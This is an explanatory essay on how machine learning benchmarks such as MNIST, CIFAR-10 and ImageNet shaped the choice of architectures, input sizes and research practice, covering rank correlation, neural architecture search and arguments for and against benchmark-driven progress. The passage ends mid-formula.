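# How benchmarks steer machine learning research: the benchmark lottery, input format and the choice of architectures

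## What a benchmark is and how it can steer research

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule on which researchers compare methods. The word comes from land surveyors, who rested a levelling rod on a mark in a fixed surface and measured heights from there (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). The word was later used in buying computers, and by 1976 the US government was using standard sets of mock programs to help decide which ones to buy (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*). Benchmarks came to artificial intelligence in the late 1980s through DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded many projects that promised a lot, and its officials wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. They published training data for narrow problems such as speech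 recognition and judged competitors on unseen data.

Researchers disagree about whether this practice picks the best methods. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method succeeds partly because it happens to suit the tests its field has accepted. Moritz Hardt, in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), accepts most of the complaints against benchmarks but holds that they worked, since models that rank high on one image dataset tend to rank high on others. Much of the disagreement is about whether the size, layout and quantity of data in a few popular tests decided which architectures (neural network designs) researchers kept.

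### One small benchmark, part by part

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a predictive benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998, has all four and is small enough to describe in full.

The task is to identify the digit in a small grey image. The most common version, which the textbook chapter *Datasets* describes, has 60,000 training images, which builders may use in any way they like to train a model, and 10,000 test images, which they use only to measure its performance. Separate test images are necessary because a program that stored every training image with its label would answer perfectly on those images but might still fail on new ones. Everyone uses the same split, so two groups can compare results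 by sharing only their scores.

The metric turns 10,000 answers into one number. For MNIST it is the error rate, the share of test images that a model gets wrong. For a model f and n test examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, the general form is

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

where ℓ is here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish this measured error from the expected error, which is the model's average over endless new examples of the same kind. The measured figure is a fair estimate of the expected one if the model is independent of the test images, if the images are independent samples from a single source, and if there are enough of them. Ten thousand images are plenty for telling an error of 12 percent from one of 5 percent. Near the top of the ranking they are barely enough: at an error of 1 percent, chance in the selection of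 test images typically shifts the figure by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The leaderboard lists methods by score. LeCun kept an informal one on a personal website, and these are some of its entries from February 1999:

| Method | Treatment of the images | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | none | 12.0 |
| Linear classifier | slant removed | 8.4 |
| Two-layer network, 300 hidden units | none | 4.7 |
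| Two-layer network, 300 hidden units | slant removed | 1.6 |
| Two-layer network, 1,000 hidden units | none | 4.5 |
| LeNet-5 | none | 0.95 |
| LeNet-5 | distorted copies added for training | 0.8 |
| Virtual support vector machine | distorted copies added for training | 0.8 |
| Boosted LeNet-4 | distorted copies added for training | 0.7 |

Researchers call the best-scoring method the state of the art. On MNIST, that method now reaches about 99.87 percent accuracy, and researchers consider the benchmark essentially solved. Many newer benchmarks are suites, which combine scores from several tasks into one ranking, so their makers must also decide how much each task counts.

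### Architecture, input format and inductive bias

The methods on LeCun's list differ in several ways at once. One is architecture, which means a network's layers and how they connect, before any training. In the two-layer network, every hidden unit receives every pixel. LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the picture, so a filter that has learned to detect a certain stroke in one corner detects it anywhere.

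Input format is the size, shape and layout of the data a model receives. An MNIST image is a square of 28 by 28 pixels, which a program can pass to the model as that square or as a single row of 784 numbers. Both layouts are common. Krizhevsky, one of the makers of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, distributes each picture as a row of 3,072 values, while Keras' *CIFAR10 small images classification dataset* supplies the same pictures as grids of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. How the images are prepared can matter as much as the network. Removing the slant from the MNIST digits cut the error of the smaller two-layer network from 4.7 to 1.6 percent, while more than tripling its hidden units without removing the slant cut the error only to 4.5 percent.

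Inductive bias is what an architecture assumes about data before training. Every learning method has some, because without assumptions there is no basis for predictions about unseen examples, as *Datasets* explains. A convolutional network assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. If someone shuffled the 784 pixels of every image into the same new order, the two-layer network would learn the shuffled digits as well as the originals, since it treats all pixel positions alike, but LeNet-5 would lose the neighbourhoods its filters depend on. The format of a benchmark's data can therefore in principle change which architecture looks better, though experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with real benchmarks.

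### How a benchmark can steer research

Benchmarks influence research well before anyone submits a paper. The linguist Kenneth Church, whom *Datasets* quotes on DARPA's speech programme, recalled that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. At that pace, researchers use the benchmark for small design decisions as well as final comparisons, keeping changes that lower the error and dropping those that raise it. Researchers also use some benchmarks to screen architectures for others. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay describes how model builders often tried out architectures on CIFAR-10 and then scaled the promising ones up to the far larger ImageNet.

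Reviewers are researchers who advise a conference on which papers to accept. Dehghani and colleagues write that any researcher in the field will eventually hear reviewers complain that a method lacks results on a particular dataset or falls short of the state of the art there. Authors learn to choose safe tests in response. In *Position*, Oh (2026) likewise treats requests for comparison with the latest best method as routine, and finds that often more than 30 percent of papers at major conferences claim "state-of-the-art" results in their abstracts.

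Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, used a language model to sort the criticisms in reviews of 4,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. The most common complaints about experiments included weak or missing comparison methods and too few datasets. In a statistical model of the reviewers' scores, faults in the experiments carried more weight than any other weakness except a lack of novelty. This is a correlation, and it does not show which datasets the reviewers had in mind. Asking for more datasets could even reduce the influence of any single benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues also note that the organisers of some language processing conferences have told reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it misses the state of the art.

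Meanwhile, code and know-how build up around a test that many people use. Researchers copy one another's programs, trained weights and hyperparameters (the settings a person chooses before training, such as how large a step the model takes after each error). According to Dehghani and colleagues, most papers that build on the Vision Transformer, an architecture that reads an image as a sequence of patches, start from the weights its inventors released. A close relative of the Vision Transformer can load those weights and save a great deal of computation, but an architecture with different layers generally cannot. This makes popular architectures more likely to be used again, and the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* observes the same of benchmarks. Researchers need older results to compare a new result with, and those exist only for tests that others have already run.

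A newcomer therefore competes against rivals that many people have tuned, which can be a considerable handicap. Krizhevsky reports an error of 18 percent for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and 15 percent for the same architecture after Jasper Snoek tuned its hyperparameters with an automatic search. A new design that was two points better than this network under equal tuning would have an error of 16 percent with untuned settings. A reader of the leaderboard would compare that with the old design's 15 percent and conclude that the new one was worse. If researchers then abandoned the new design, nobody would do the tuning that could correct the mistake.

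### Measuring whether two datasets agree

To find out whether another benchmark would have favoured other architectures, one needs a measure of how far two datasets put the same models in the same order. Accuracies themselves will not do, because one dataset may simply be harder. Rank correlation ignores the scores and keeps only the order. It runs from 1, for identical orders, to −1, for exactly reversed ones. Take four architectures with invented accuracies on two datasets:

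| Architecture | Accuracy on dataset 1 | Rank | Accuracy on dataset 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 70% | 3 |
| B | 93% | 2 | 74% | 1 |
| C | 90% | 3 | 72% | 2 |
| D | 88% | 4 | 65% | 4 |

Kendall's tau looks at pairs. Four architectures make six pairs, and for each pair one asks whether both datasets prefer the same member. They do for A and D, B and C, B and D, and C and D. They disagree about A and B and about A and C, where dataset 1 puts A ahead and dataset 2 puts it behind. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

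τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Spearman's rho looks at how far each architecture moves. A drops two places, B and C rise one place each, and D stays put. One squares these differences and adds them up, which gives 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, and for n architectures without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4

Because of the squaring, one long fall lowers rho more than several short ones. If dataset 2 had produced the order B, A, D, C, there would again be two disagreements and tau would still be 0.33, but rho would be 0.6 because each architecture would have moved by only one place. A tau of 0.6 therefore does not mean the same as a rho of 0.6.

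With so few models, either number is weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders of four architectures, nine give a tau of 0.33 or more when compared with a fixed order, so chance alone would produce such a value more than a third of the time. A high tau can also mislead. If two datasets rank twenty models identically except that the top two change places, the rankings differ on only one pair in 190 and tau is 0.99, yet the best model is different. The order also tends to be least secure at the top. Oh compared language models in pairs on a 57-subject examination and checked whether the model with the better average had a lead that was sizeable, consistent across subjects and robust to dropping some of them. Failures were most frequent among the ten best models and became rarer as the comparison widened to the best sixty.

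### Three claims that need different evidence

Support vector machines, which separate classes by drawing the widest possible boundary between them, became a rival to neural networks during the 1990s. They did about as well on handwritten digits, and in LeCun's 1999 list one of them matches LeNet-5's error rate of 0.8 percent. *Datasets* gives this parity as one reason interest in neural networks declined in that decade, and adds that researchers were slow to recognise the networks' clear superiority on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet. One could draw three separate conclusions from this episode: that attention follows benchmarks, that different benchmarks would have picked different winners, and that the field lost something as a result. Attention might follow benchmarks that all favour the same architecture, in which case it would hardly matter which one a field adopted. Benchmarks might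 also disagree in a field where researchers paid them little attention.

Paper and citation counts, along with peer review records, can help show whether researchers' attention follows benchmarks. But a good method tends to both score well and attract researchers, so scores and attention would go together even if nobody consulted a leaderboard. Stronger evidence would come from a case where a benchmark gained or lost popularity and attention then shifted, although the methods had not changed.

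Researchers can test whether different benchmarks would have produced different winners by training the same architectures from scratch (from random weights, using only each dataset's own data), tuning them all equally, and comparing their rankings across datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat generalizing from one benchmark to others as an inference with its own conditions, including that performance holds up across related problems and kinds of data. A good estimate of a model's error on new MNIST digits does not by itself meet that condition. These experiments also mostly use architectures that became well known by doing well on existing benchmarks, so even strong agreement between the rankings is poor evidence about designs that researchers dropped early.

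A loss to the field is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same time, computing power and talent would have brought in a different class of models. Retraining today's models cannot settle this, since a neglected architecture has not had the years of refinement its rival has had. Better evidence comes from applying modern training methods to an abandoned design and seeing whether it catches up. Even if it does, the size of the loss remains uncertain, because the design may have needed hardware or data that did not exist when researchers gave it up. Anyone who claims a loss also has to weigh it against the benefits of a common test, since a field that overlooks a good architecture may still progress faster than one in which groups cannot compare their results.

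## How CIFAR-10 and ImageNet became standard tests

For most of the 2010s, researchers who designed image-recognition networks tested them mainly on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The commonly used version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. The makers of these datasets chose how large the pictures would be, what they would show and what would count as a mistake. They made these choices mostly on practical grounds, before anyone was comparing today's architectures, and later researchers worked within them.

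### Why the pictures are 32 by 32 pixels

CIFAR-10 takes its pictures from an older collection, Tiny Images, which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman described in *80 million tiny images* (2008). They wanted to know how well a computer could recognise a new picture by finding the most similar pictures in a collection and copying their labels. This method, called nearest neighbours, has no layers to design, but it needs a great many pictures. Over eight months the group searched seven image search engines for every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and kept up to 3,000 pictures per word. They downloaded 97 million pictures, and 79,302,017 remained after they removed duplicates and blank images.

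Their hardware could not hold that many pictures at full size, so they shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, which let the whole collection fit on one hard disk. To test how much information this lost, they showed six people 585 colour photographs of 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and streets, at five sizes from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels. At 32 by 32, people still named the right scene more than 80 percent of the time, only 7 percent worse than at full size. At smaller sizes, their accuracy fell quickly. In another experiment, people looking at shrunken photographs detected cars more accurately than the best programs of the day did with the originals.

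Torralba and colleagues concluded that 32 by 32 pixels was the smallest workable size for recognising things in colour pictures, but warned that some visual tasks need more detail. People could name very small objects in these pictures when they saw the whole scene, but not when the objects were cut out and shown alone. The size was a compromise between what people could recognise and how much disk space the pictures took up, and neural networks played no part in the choice.

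### How a test of generative models became a classification benchmark

The labels in Tiny Images were the search words used to find the pictures, and many were wrong. Among pictures beyond the first hundred results for a word, only about 44 percent showed what the word named. The wrong labels mattered little to Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto, because he wanted to train a generative model, which learns what pictures look like in general and needs no labels. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), he used restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with one layer of units for the pixels and another for features that the model discovers. Two other groups, one including a maker of Tiny Images, had tried similar models and got nothing useful. Krizhevsky's first attempts failed too. The model began to find edges and contours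 when he trained it on patches of 8 by 8 pixels. It later found them in whole pictures, when he used a faster program that divided the work among several computers.

Krizhevsky then needed to show that these features were useful. He could not use the obvious measure of a generative model, the probability it assigns to real pictures, because nobody can compute it for a large model of this kind. He therefore tested whether a classifier recognised objects better with the features than with raw pixels, which required correct labels.

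He and his colleagues paid students to label the pictures. Each student took one class, such as ship, and went through all the pictures found by searching for that word or a more specific one, such as frigate or ocean liner. The student threw out drawings, pictures with more than one prominent ship, and pictures for which "ship" was not a likely answer to "What is in this picture?" The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the team checked every label afterwards. The team randomly chose 5,000 of the 6,000 pictures in each class for the training set and put the rest in the test set. CIFAR stands for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which paid for the work.

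CIFAR-10's labels were for classification from the start, but the project itself was meant to evaluate deep generative models. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2009) entry gives that as the dataset's purpose and adds that researchers later adopted it for classification. Krizhevsky compared ten classifiers, none of them a convolutional network, and found that features learned from two million unlabelled pictures were much better than raw pixels. By August 2010 Krizhevsky had a convolutional model with an error of 21.1 percent. Krizhevsky later published a convolutional baseline in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that reached 11 percent using only the 50,000 labelled pictures and altered copies of them. Most later comparisons also used only the labelled pictures, so CIFAR-10 became a test of which architecture learns best from a small labelled set, and researchers largely stopped using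 it to study learning from unlabelled pictures, its original subject.

Because of the students' instructions, every CIFAR-10 picture has one main object, usually near the middle, and the model never has to find it in a crowded scene. Krizhevsky measured how pixels vary together in Tiny Images and found that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones only weakly. Convolutional networks are designed around this pattern, but it is found in photographs in general, so it is no evidence that CIFAR-10 in particular was biased towards such networks.

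Tiny Images is no longer available. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that some of its classes had racist or misogynistic slurs as names, and they called for those classes to be removed. The slurs came from WordNet, and nobody had looked through the search results. The makers withdrew the whole collection, explaining that with 80 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels "it can be difficult for people to visually recognize its content" (quoted in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, 2020). The small size had seemed acceptable in 2008 because people could recognise the pictures in an experiment, but they only had to choose among 15 kinds of scene. CIFAR-10 stayed in use because it has its own labels and ten harmless classes, but researchers can no longer get a second test set from the same source through the makers.

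### ImageNet and its thousand classes

ImageNet also started from WordNet, but its makers kept the photographs at full size and had people check them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. For each category, the team searched the web with all the synonyms in WordNet, added the name of the broader category where that helped ("whippet dog" for whippet), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared each candidate image with a definition and voted on whether it showed the object. The number of votes required depended on the category, because people agree more readily on what a cat is than on what a Burmese cat is. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, according to *Datasets*. By August 2014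 the collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

The benchmark uses part of this collection. From 2010 to 2017 the organisers ran a yearly competition with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress, and a test set of at least 100,000 images. After the first year they kept the test labels secret, and teams submitted their predictions to a server. The leading competition before it, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010, so the ImageNet competition had roughly 70 times as many images.

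The list of ImageNet challenge categories took three years to settle. In 2010 the organisers drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they added a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object, which makes little sense for a category like "New Zealand beach", and they replaced 321 categories. In 2012 they swapped 90 more for dog breeds, to test fine distinctions between similar things. They didn't change the list after that, and researchers still use the 2012 version.

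Sources disagree about how many dog breeds the ImageNet challenge includes. Russakovsky and colleagues write 120, while *Datasets* counts 118, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The class list supports 118, since domestic breeds occupy positions 151 to 268, counting from zero. The figure of 120 probably comes from the challenge's separate 2012 dog-recognition task, which had 120 classes and included wild species such as the dingo. Either way, nearly an eighth of the benchmark tests whether a model can tell dogs apart, which favors architectures that are good at fine texture and small differences in shape more than a random thousand nouns would.

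Each ImageNet photograph has a single official label, even if it shows several things. If a picture of a bowl on a table is labelled "bowl", a program that answers "table" is marked wrong, although the picture does show a table. The organisers therefore let each program name five categories and counted an error only if the official label was not among them. The share of images with such an error is called the top-5 error. Researchers now more often report a stricter measure, top-1 accuracy, which is the share of images for which the program's first answer matches the label.

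### AlexNet and the results of the challenge

These are the winning top-5 errors for classification, among teams that used only the training images provided:

| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2 |
| 2011 | XRCE | hand-designed features, linear support vector machines | 25.8 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | convolutional network | 16.4 |
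| 2013 | Clarifai | several convolutional networks averaged | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | deeper convolutional network | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | convolutional networks of up to 152 layers | 3.6 |

The first two winners worked in stages. People wrote programs that measured edges and textures around many points of the image, other programs summarised the measurements in a long list of numbers, and only the last stage, the classifier, learned from the labels. The 2012 winner was a convolutional network by Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, which other researchers soon called AlexNet. It took the colour values of the pixels as input and learned everything else, with 60 million adjustable weights. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that chance in the selection of test images would shift AlexNet's score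 by no more than about 0.4 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. The lower figure of 15.3 percent that is sometimes quoted for AlexNet belongs to an entry that had extra training data.

Within a year, deep convolutional networks dominated the ImageNet challenge. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams did. This is good evidence that researchers' attention follows benchmark results, because convolutional networks were not new. One of them, LeNet-5, had recognized digits in the 1990s, but many vision researchers had not worked on such networks since.

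It is harder to tell how much AlexNet's victory owed to its architecture and how much to the size of the benchmark. The organisers credit the large training set together with an efficient program and graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A network with 60 million weights can memorise a small dataset instead of learning from it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in their 2012 paper that even on ImageNet their network would have overfitted badly without a technique that increased the number of training images. Trained from scratch on the 20,000 pictures of PASCAL VOC, it would have had a much poorer chance against methods that used hand-designed features. Collecting a million labelled photographs thus helped determine which kind of method looked best, although the organisers had not done it for the sake of neural networks.

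### Where 224 by 224 came from

The same trick produced ImageNet's usual input size. ImageNet photographs vary in shape and average several hundred pixels in width, but AlexNet's final layers needed an input of fixed size. Krizhevsky and his colleagues shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels and cut out the central square. During training they cut a patch of 224 by 224 pixels from a random position in that square and sometimes mirrored it. With 32 possible shifts in each direction and two mirror versions, one photograph yields 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 slightly different training images. For the test they averaged the network's ten predictions for the four corner patches, the central patch and the mirror images of all five.

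The designers therefore chose 224 according to how much room they wanted for shifting the patch. Later designers had another reason to keep it, because networks such as ResNet halve the width and height of their internal maps five times, and 224 halves evenly to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. Using the same size also made new results comparable with old ones and let people reuse trained weights. Cropping does little harm on this benchmark because the objects are large. In the average ImageNet category the object fills 35.8 percent of the picture, compared with 24.1 percent in PASCAL VOC.

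By 2017 the custom applied mainly to small and medium networks. Designers seeking the highest score used inputs of 299, 320 or 331 pixels. Larger inputs show more detail but require more computation, and how fast the computation grows with input size depends on the architecture.

### Trying ideas on CIFAR-10 and scaling them up

At 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet also has about 26 times as many images, so a full pass through it processes roughly 1,250 times as many pixels. CIFAR-10 is also only a 163-megabyte download. Someone with a single GPU could try dozens of ideas on CIFAR-10 in the time one ImageNet experiment would take.

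The AlexNet paper already used both datasets. It trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 to show that a simpler kind of unit sped up learning. The network reached a 25 percent training error six times faster with these units than with the usual ones. The paper also found that a normalisation step cut error on CIFAR-10 from 13 to 11 percent. The ResNet paper used both datasets too. To study the effects of great depth, it trained networks of up to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10, far more than on ImageNet.

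Moving a design from one dataset to the other requires some changes. The ImageNet version of ResNet begins with a wide filter and a pooling step, which together shrink a 224-pixel input to 56 pixels before the main layers start. The same opening would reduce a CIFAR-10 picture to only 8 by 8 positions. The CIFAR-10 version therefore starts with a small filter that doesn't shrink the picture, and it has three stages of layers instead of four. Researchers who speak of the same architecture on both datasets usually mean that both versions repeat the same block of layers.

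### One architecture search, step by step

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) automated this habit. It introduced NASNet, an architecture found by neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program proposes and tests network designs. An earlier search by two of the researchers had used 800 GPUs for 28 days on CIFAR-10 alone, so a search on ImageNet itself would have taken too much computation. They searched on CIFAR-10 instead and transferred the result to ImageNet.

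This required a design that did not depend on image size. The researchers set the network's overall layout by hand, as a stack of repeated modules called cells. A normal cell keeps the width and height of its input, and a reduction cell halves them. A network for ImageNet has more reduction cells than one for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet's images are larger, but the cells have the same internal structure. The search only had to find one good cell of each type.

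A small neural network, the controller, builds a cell from five blocks. For each block it makes five choices: two inputs from among the results available so far, an operation for each input, and whether to add the two outcomes or place them side by side. There are 13 operations to choose from. The first block has two possible inputs, the second three, and so on up to six for the fifth, so the number of ways to specify one cell is

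(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 13¹⁰ × 2⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸

Many of these cells are equivalent, but there are far too many to search exhaustively. The range of designs is still narrow, because every operation is a convolution, a pooling step (which keeps the largest or the average value in a small area) or a copy of the input. The authors picked these operations because they were common in published convolutional networks. The search could therefore only return another convolutional network, even if a different kind of architecture might have done better on CIFAR-10.

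A GPU trained each of the controller's proposed networks for 20 passes over 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, then measured its accuracy on the other 5,000. That accuracy served as a reward for updating the controller's weights, which made choices from successful networks more likely. The search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days, although the paper's footnote gives the unit as GPU-hours. The paper also reports a search that chose cells at random from the same options. The best random cell was a little over one percentage point worse on CIFAR-10 than the controller's, so a good part of the success came from the options that people had put on the list.

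The researchers then built a large NASNet from the best cell and trained it on CIFAR-10. Its error averaged 2.40 percent over five runs, compared with the previous record of 2.56 percent, held by Shake-Shake. The difference amounts to 16 of the 10,000 test images, about as much as chance in the choice of test images typically produces. Both results also relied on cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random square of each picture. Without it, NASNet had an error of 2.97 percent and Shake-Shake 2.86 percent, so their ranking depended on how they were trained.

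For ImageNet, Zoph and colleagues kept the cells but none of the weights. They stacked more cells, trained from scratch and compared the results with networks that people had designed:

| Network | Input width (pixels) | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet | 224 | 0.52 | 70.9 |
| NASNet-A, small | 224 | 0.56 | 74.0 |
| Inception V2 | 224 | 1.94 | 74.8 |
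| NASNet-A, medium | 299 | 2.35 | 78.6 |
| SENet | 320 | 42.3 | 82.7 |
| NASNet-A, large | 331 | 23.8 | 82.7 |

The large NASNet matched the best known result with little more than half the computation, and the small one beat a model that used similar computation by three points at the same input size. These gains are much clearer than the one on CIFAR-10. The comparison with Inception V2 is less clear because the NASNet in that pair used larger images as well as a different architecture.

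NASNet shows that a design chosen on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 pictures can be excellent on photographs a hundred times larger. Nobody ran the same search on ImageNet, so it is unknown whether that would have led to the same design. The paper gives a small hint that the choice might have differed, because the second and third best cells, NASNet-B and NASNet-C, changed places between the two datasets, although the gaps were slight.

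Other groups soon copied the procedure. *SNAS* (2018) found its cells on CIFAR-10 with a different search method and named transfer to larger datasets as a crucial criterion for judging them. *Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search with Almost No Training* (2020) called searching on CIFAR-10 and transferring elsewhere "a common approach". An architecture had to do well on CIFAR-10 before anyone tried it on a larger dataset such as ImageNet. The procedure would therefore discard a design that needed larger pictures or more data to show its strengths, and the published results would not mention it.

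### How researchers use the two datasets now

Neither dataset leaves much room for improvement in classification. The last winner of the ImageNet challenge, in 2017, had a top-5 error of 2.3 percent. A few years earlier, Andrej Karpathy, one of the organisers, had practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 test images by hand, getting 5.1 percent wrong. Since 2022 the best models have reached a top-1 accuracy of about 91 percent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the Vision Transformer reached an error of 0.5 percent in 2021 after pretraining on a far larger collection. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in the same year that about 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10's test labels and 6 percent of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. A higher score may therefore only mean that a model reproduces more of the labellers' mistakes.

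Courses now teach the ImageNet challenge partly as history. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) covers it in a chapter on classic architectures. The next chapter is on transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is the starting point for another. Transfer learning is also how ImageNet is usually used in practice, as *Datasets* notes. For example, a company that wants to sort photographs of machine parts can start from weights trained on ImageNet and needs far fewer pictures of its own.

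Researchers also use both datasets to test image generators, and CIFAR-10 itself came out of work on image generation. Papers on image generators routinely report how closely the output resembles ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, and some, such as the 2025 paper on one-step generation by Zhengyang Geng and colleagues, also give results for CIFAR-10. The scores still differ enough to tell methods apart.

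Training on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, so researchers still use it to try out training methods. Since accuracy no longer distinguishes these methods, some researchers compete on how fast a network can reach a fixed accuracy. In late 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. In one of its first demonstrations, Muon cut the record for reaching 94 percent on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single GPU. The following year the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion weights.

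## The case that benchmarks pick good methods

Defenders of benchmarks can point to methods like Muon, which set a CIFAR-10 speed record and was later used to train a language model with a trillion weights. They can also point much further back, to speech recognition and machine translation, which lost their US government funding in the 1970s and regained it by submitting to regular tests.

### The common task method

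The overpromising that later troubled DARPA's officials was already plain in 1966. That year, Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. Also in 1966, a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, advised the US government to limit its spending on machine translation to realistic, short-range goals. In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition too, writing that its researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, so that the work was "an experience, not an experiment". The linguist Mark Liberman blames the committee's report and Pierce's 1969 critique for the lack of any US funding for research on either subject from 1975 to 1986.

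Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding in 1986 with a new condition. Everyone would work on the same well-defined task with the same data, and a neutral body, the US standards institute NIST, would score the results by a rule fixed in advance. This became known as the common task method. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters and had sent the data to other researchers, but DARPA had the money and authority to make the method the norm.

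Many researchers disliked the idea. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought that measuring a hopeless project would not make it less hopeless, and speech researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. According to Liberman, it worked anyway because it helped both funders and researchers. An outside test protected funders against "glamour and deceit", so they could risk paying for the work, and falling error rates gave them a reason to go on paying. Researchers gained a quick way to check small changes and a community in which everyone worked on the same problem and could compare notes. Many groups found this community so valuable that they took part without any funding.

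Speech and language research then had nearly continuous funding for three decades. Some of the success may be due to Wayne's skill as a manager, since he also did work outside the contests, such as finding out which government offices needed the research and what would persuade them. Most of Liberman's reasons explain why the field got money and moved fast, but they don't show that it moved towards the best methods. Showing that requires some assurance that the method with the best score is really better, which is the subject of Moritz Hardt's work.

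### Why benchmarks should have failed

Hardt reduces benchmarking to two rules: researchers may do anything with the training set, and results on the test set determine the ranking. Researchers may use any architecture, trick or hunch without explaining why it works. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about Hardt's research group, the benchmark is the only check on this freedom. In the conference talk *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) called benchmarks the keystone of the field and added that researchers know little about them.

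By the standards of statistics, the check should not have worked. The trouble is not that many people use the same test set. Suppose researchers fix k models in advance and then measure them all on n test examples. The chance that any of the measured error rates is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2nε²)

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so with 95 percent confidence, a single model's measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of its true error. More than 15,000 papers have reported CIFAR-10 results, but even 15,000 models would all be within 2.6 points, because the margin grows very slowly with the number of models.

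This guarantee holds only if nobody uses the test scores to choose the next model, but everybody does that on a public leaderboard. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and sees the score of each. They keep the sheets that by luck got slightly more than half right, reverse every answer on the others, and then answer each question by majority vote among the 1,000 sheets. The result scores about 60 percent on this test but 50 percent on any new one. Statisticians therefore recommended locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay.

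Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet, but improvements on the old test corresponded to even larger improvements on the new one. Hardt concludes that the lasting product of a benchmark is its ranking of models. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the better of two models usually stays better. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

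A ranking should be more stable than a score for two statistical reasons. If the new images are harder, all the scores fall together and the order can stay the same. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the gap between their scores less sensitive to the choice of images. If two models each get 500 of 10,000 test images wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, the random choice of images would typically shift the gap by 0.3 percentage points. If they share 400 of the 500 mistakes, the shift is only 0.14 points, because only the images on which they differ affect the comparison.

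Wrong labels do less damage to rankings too. Suppose a yes-or-no test has a random tenth of its labels wrong. A model with a true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

0.1 + 0.8a

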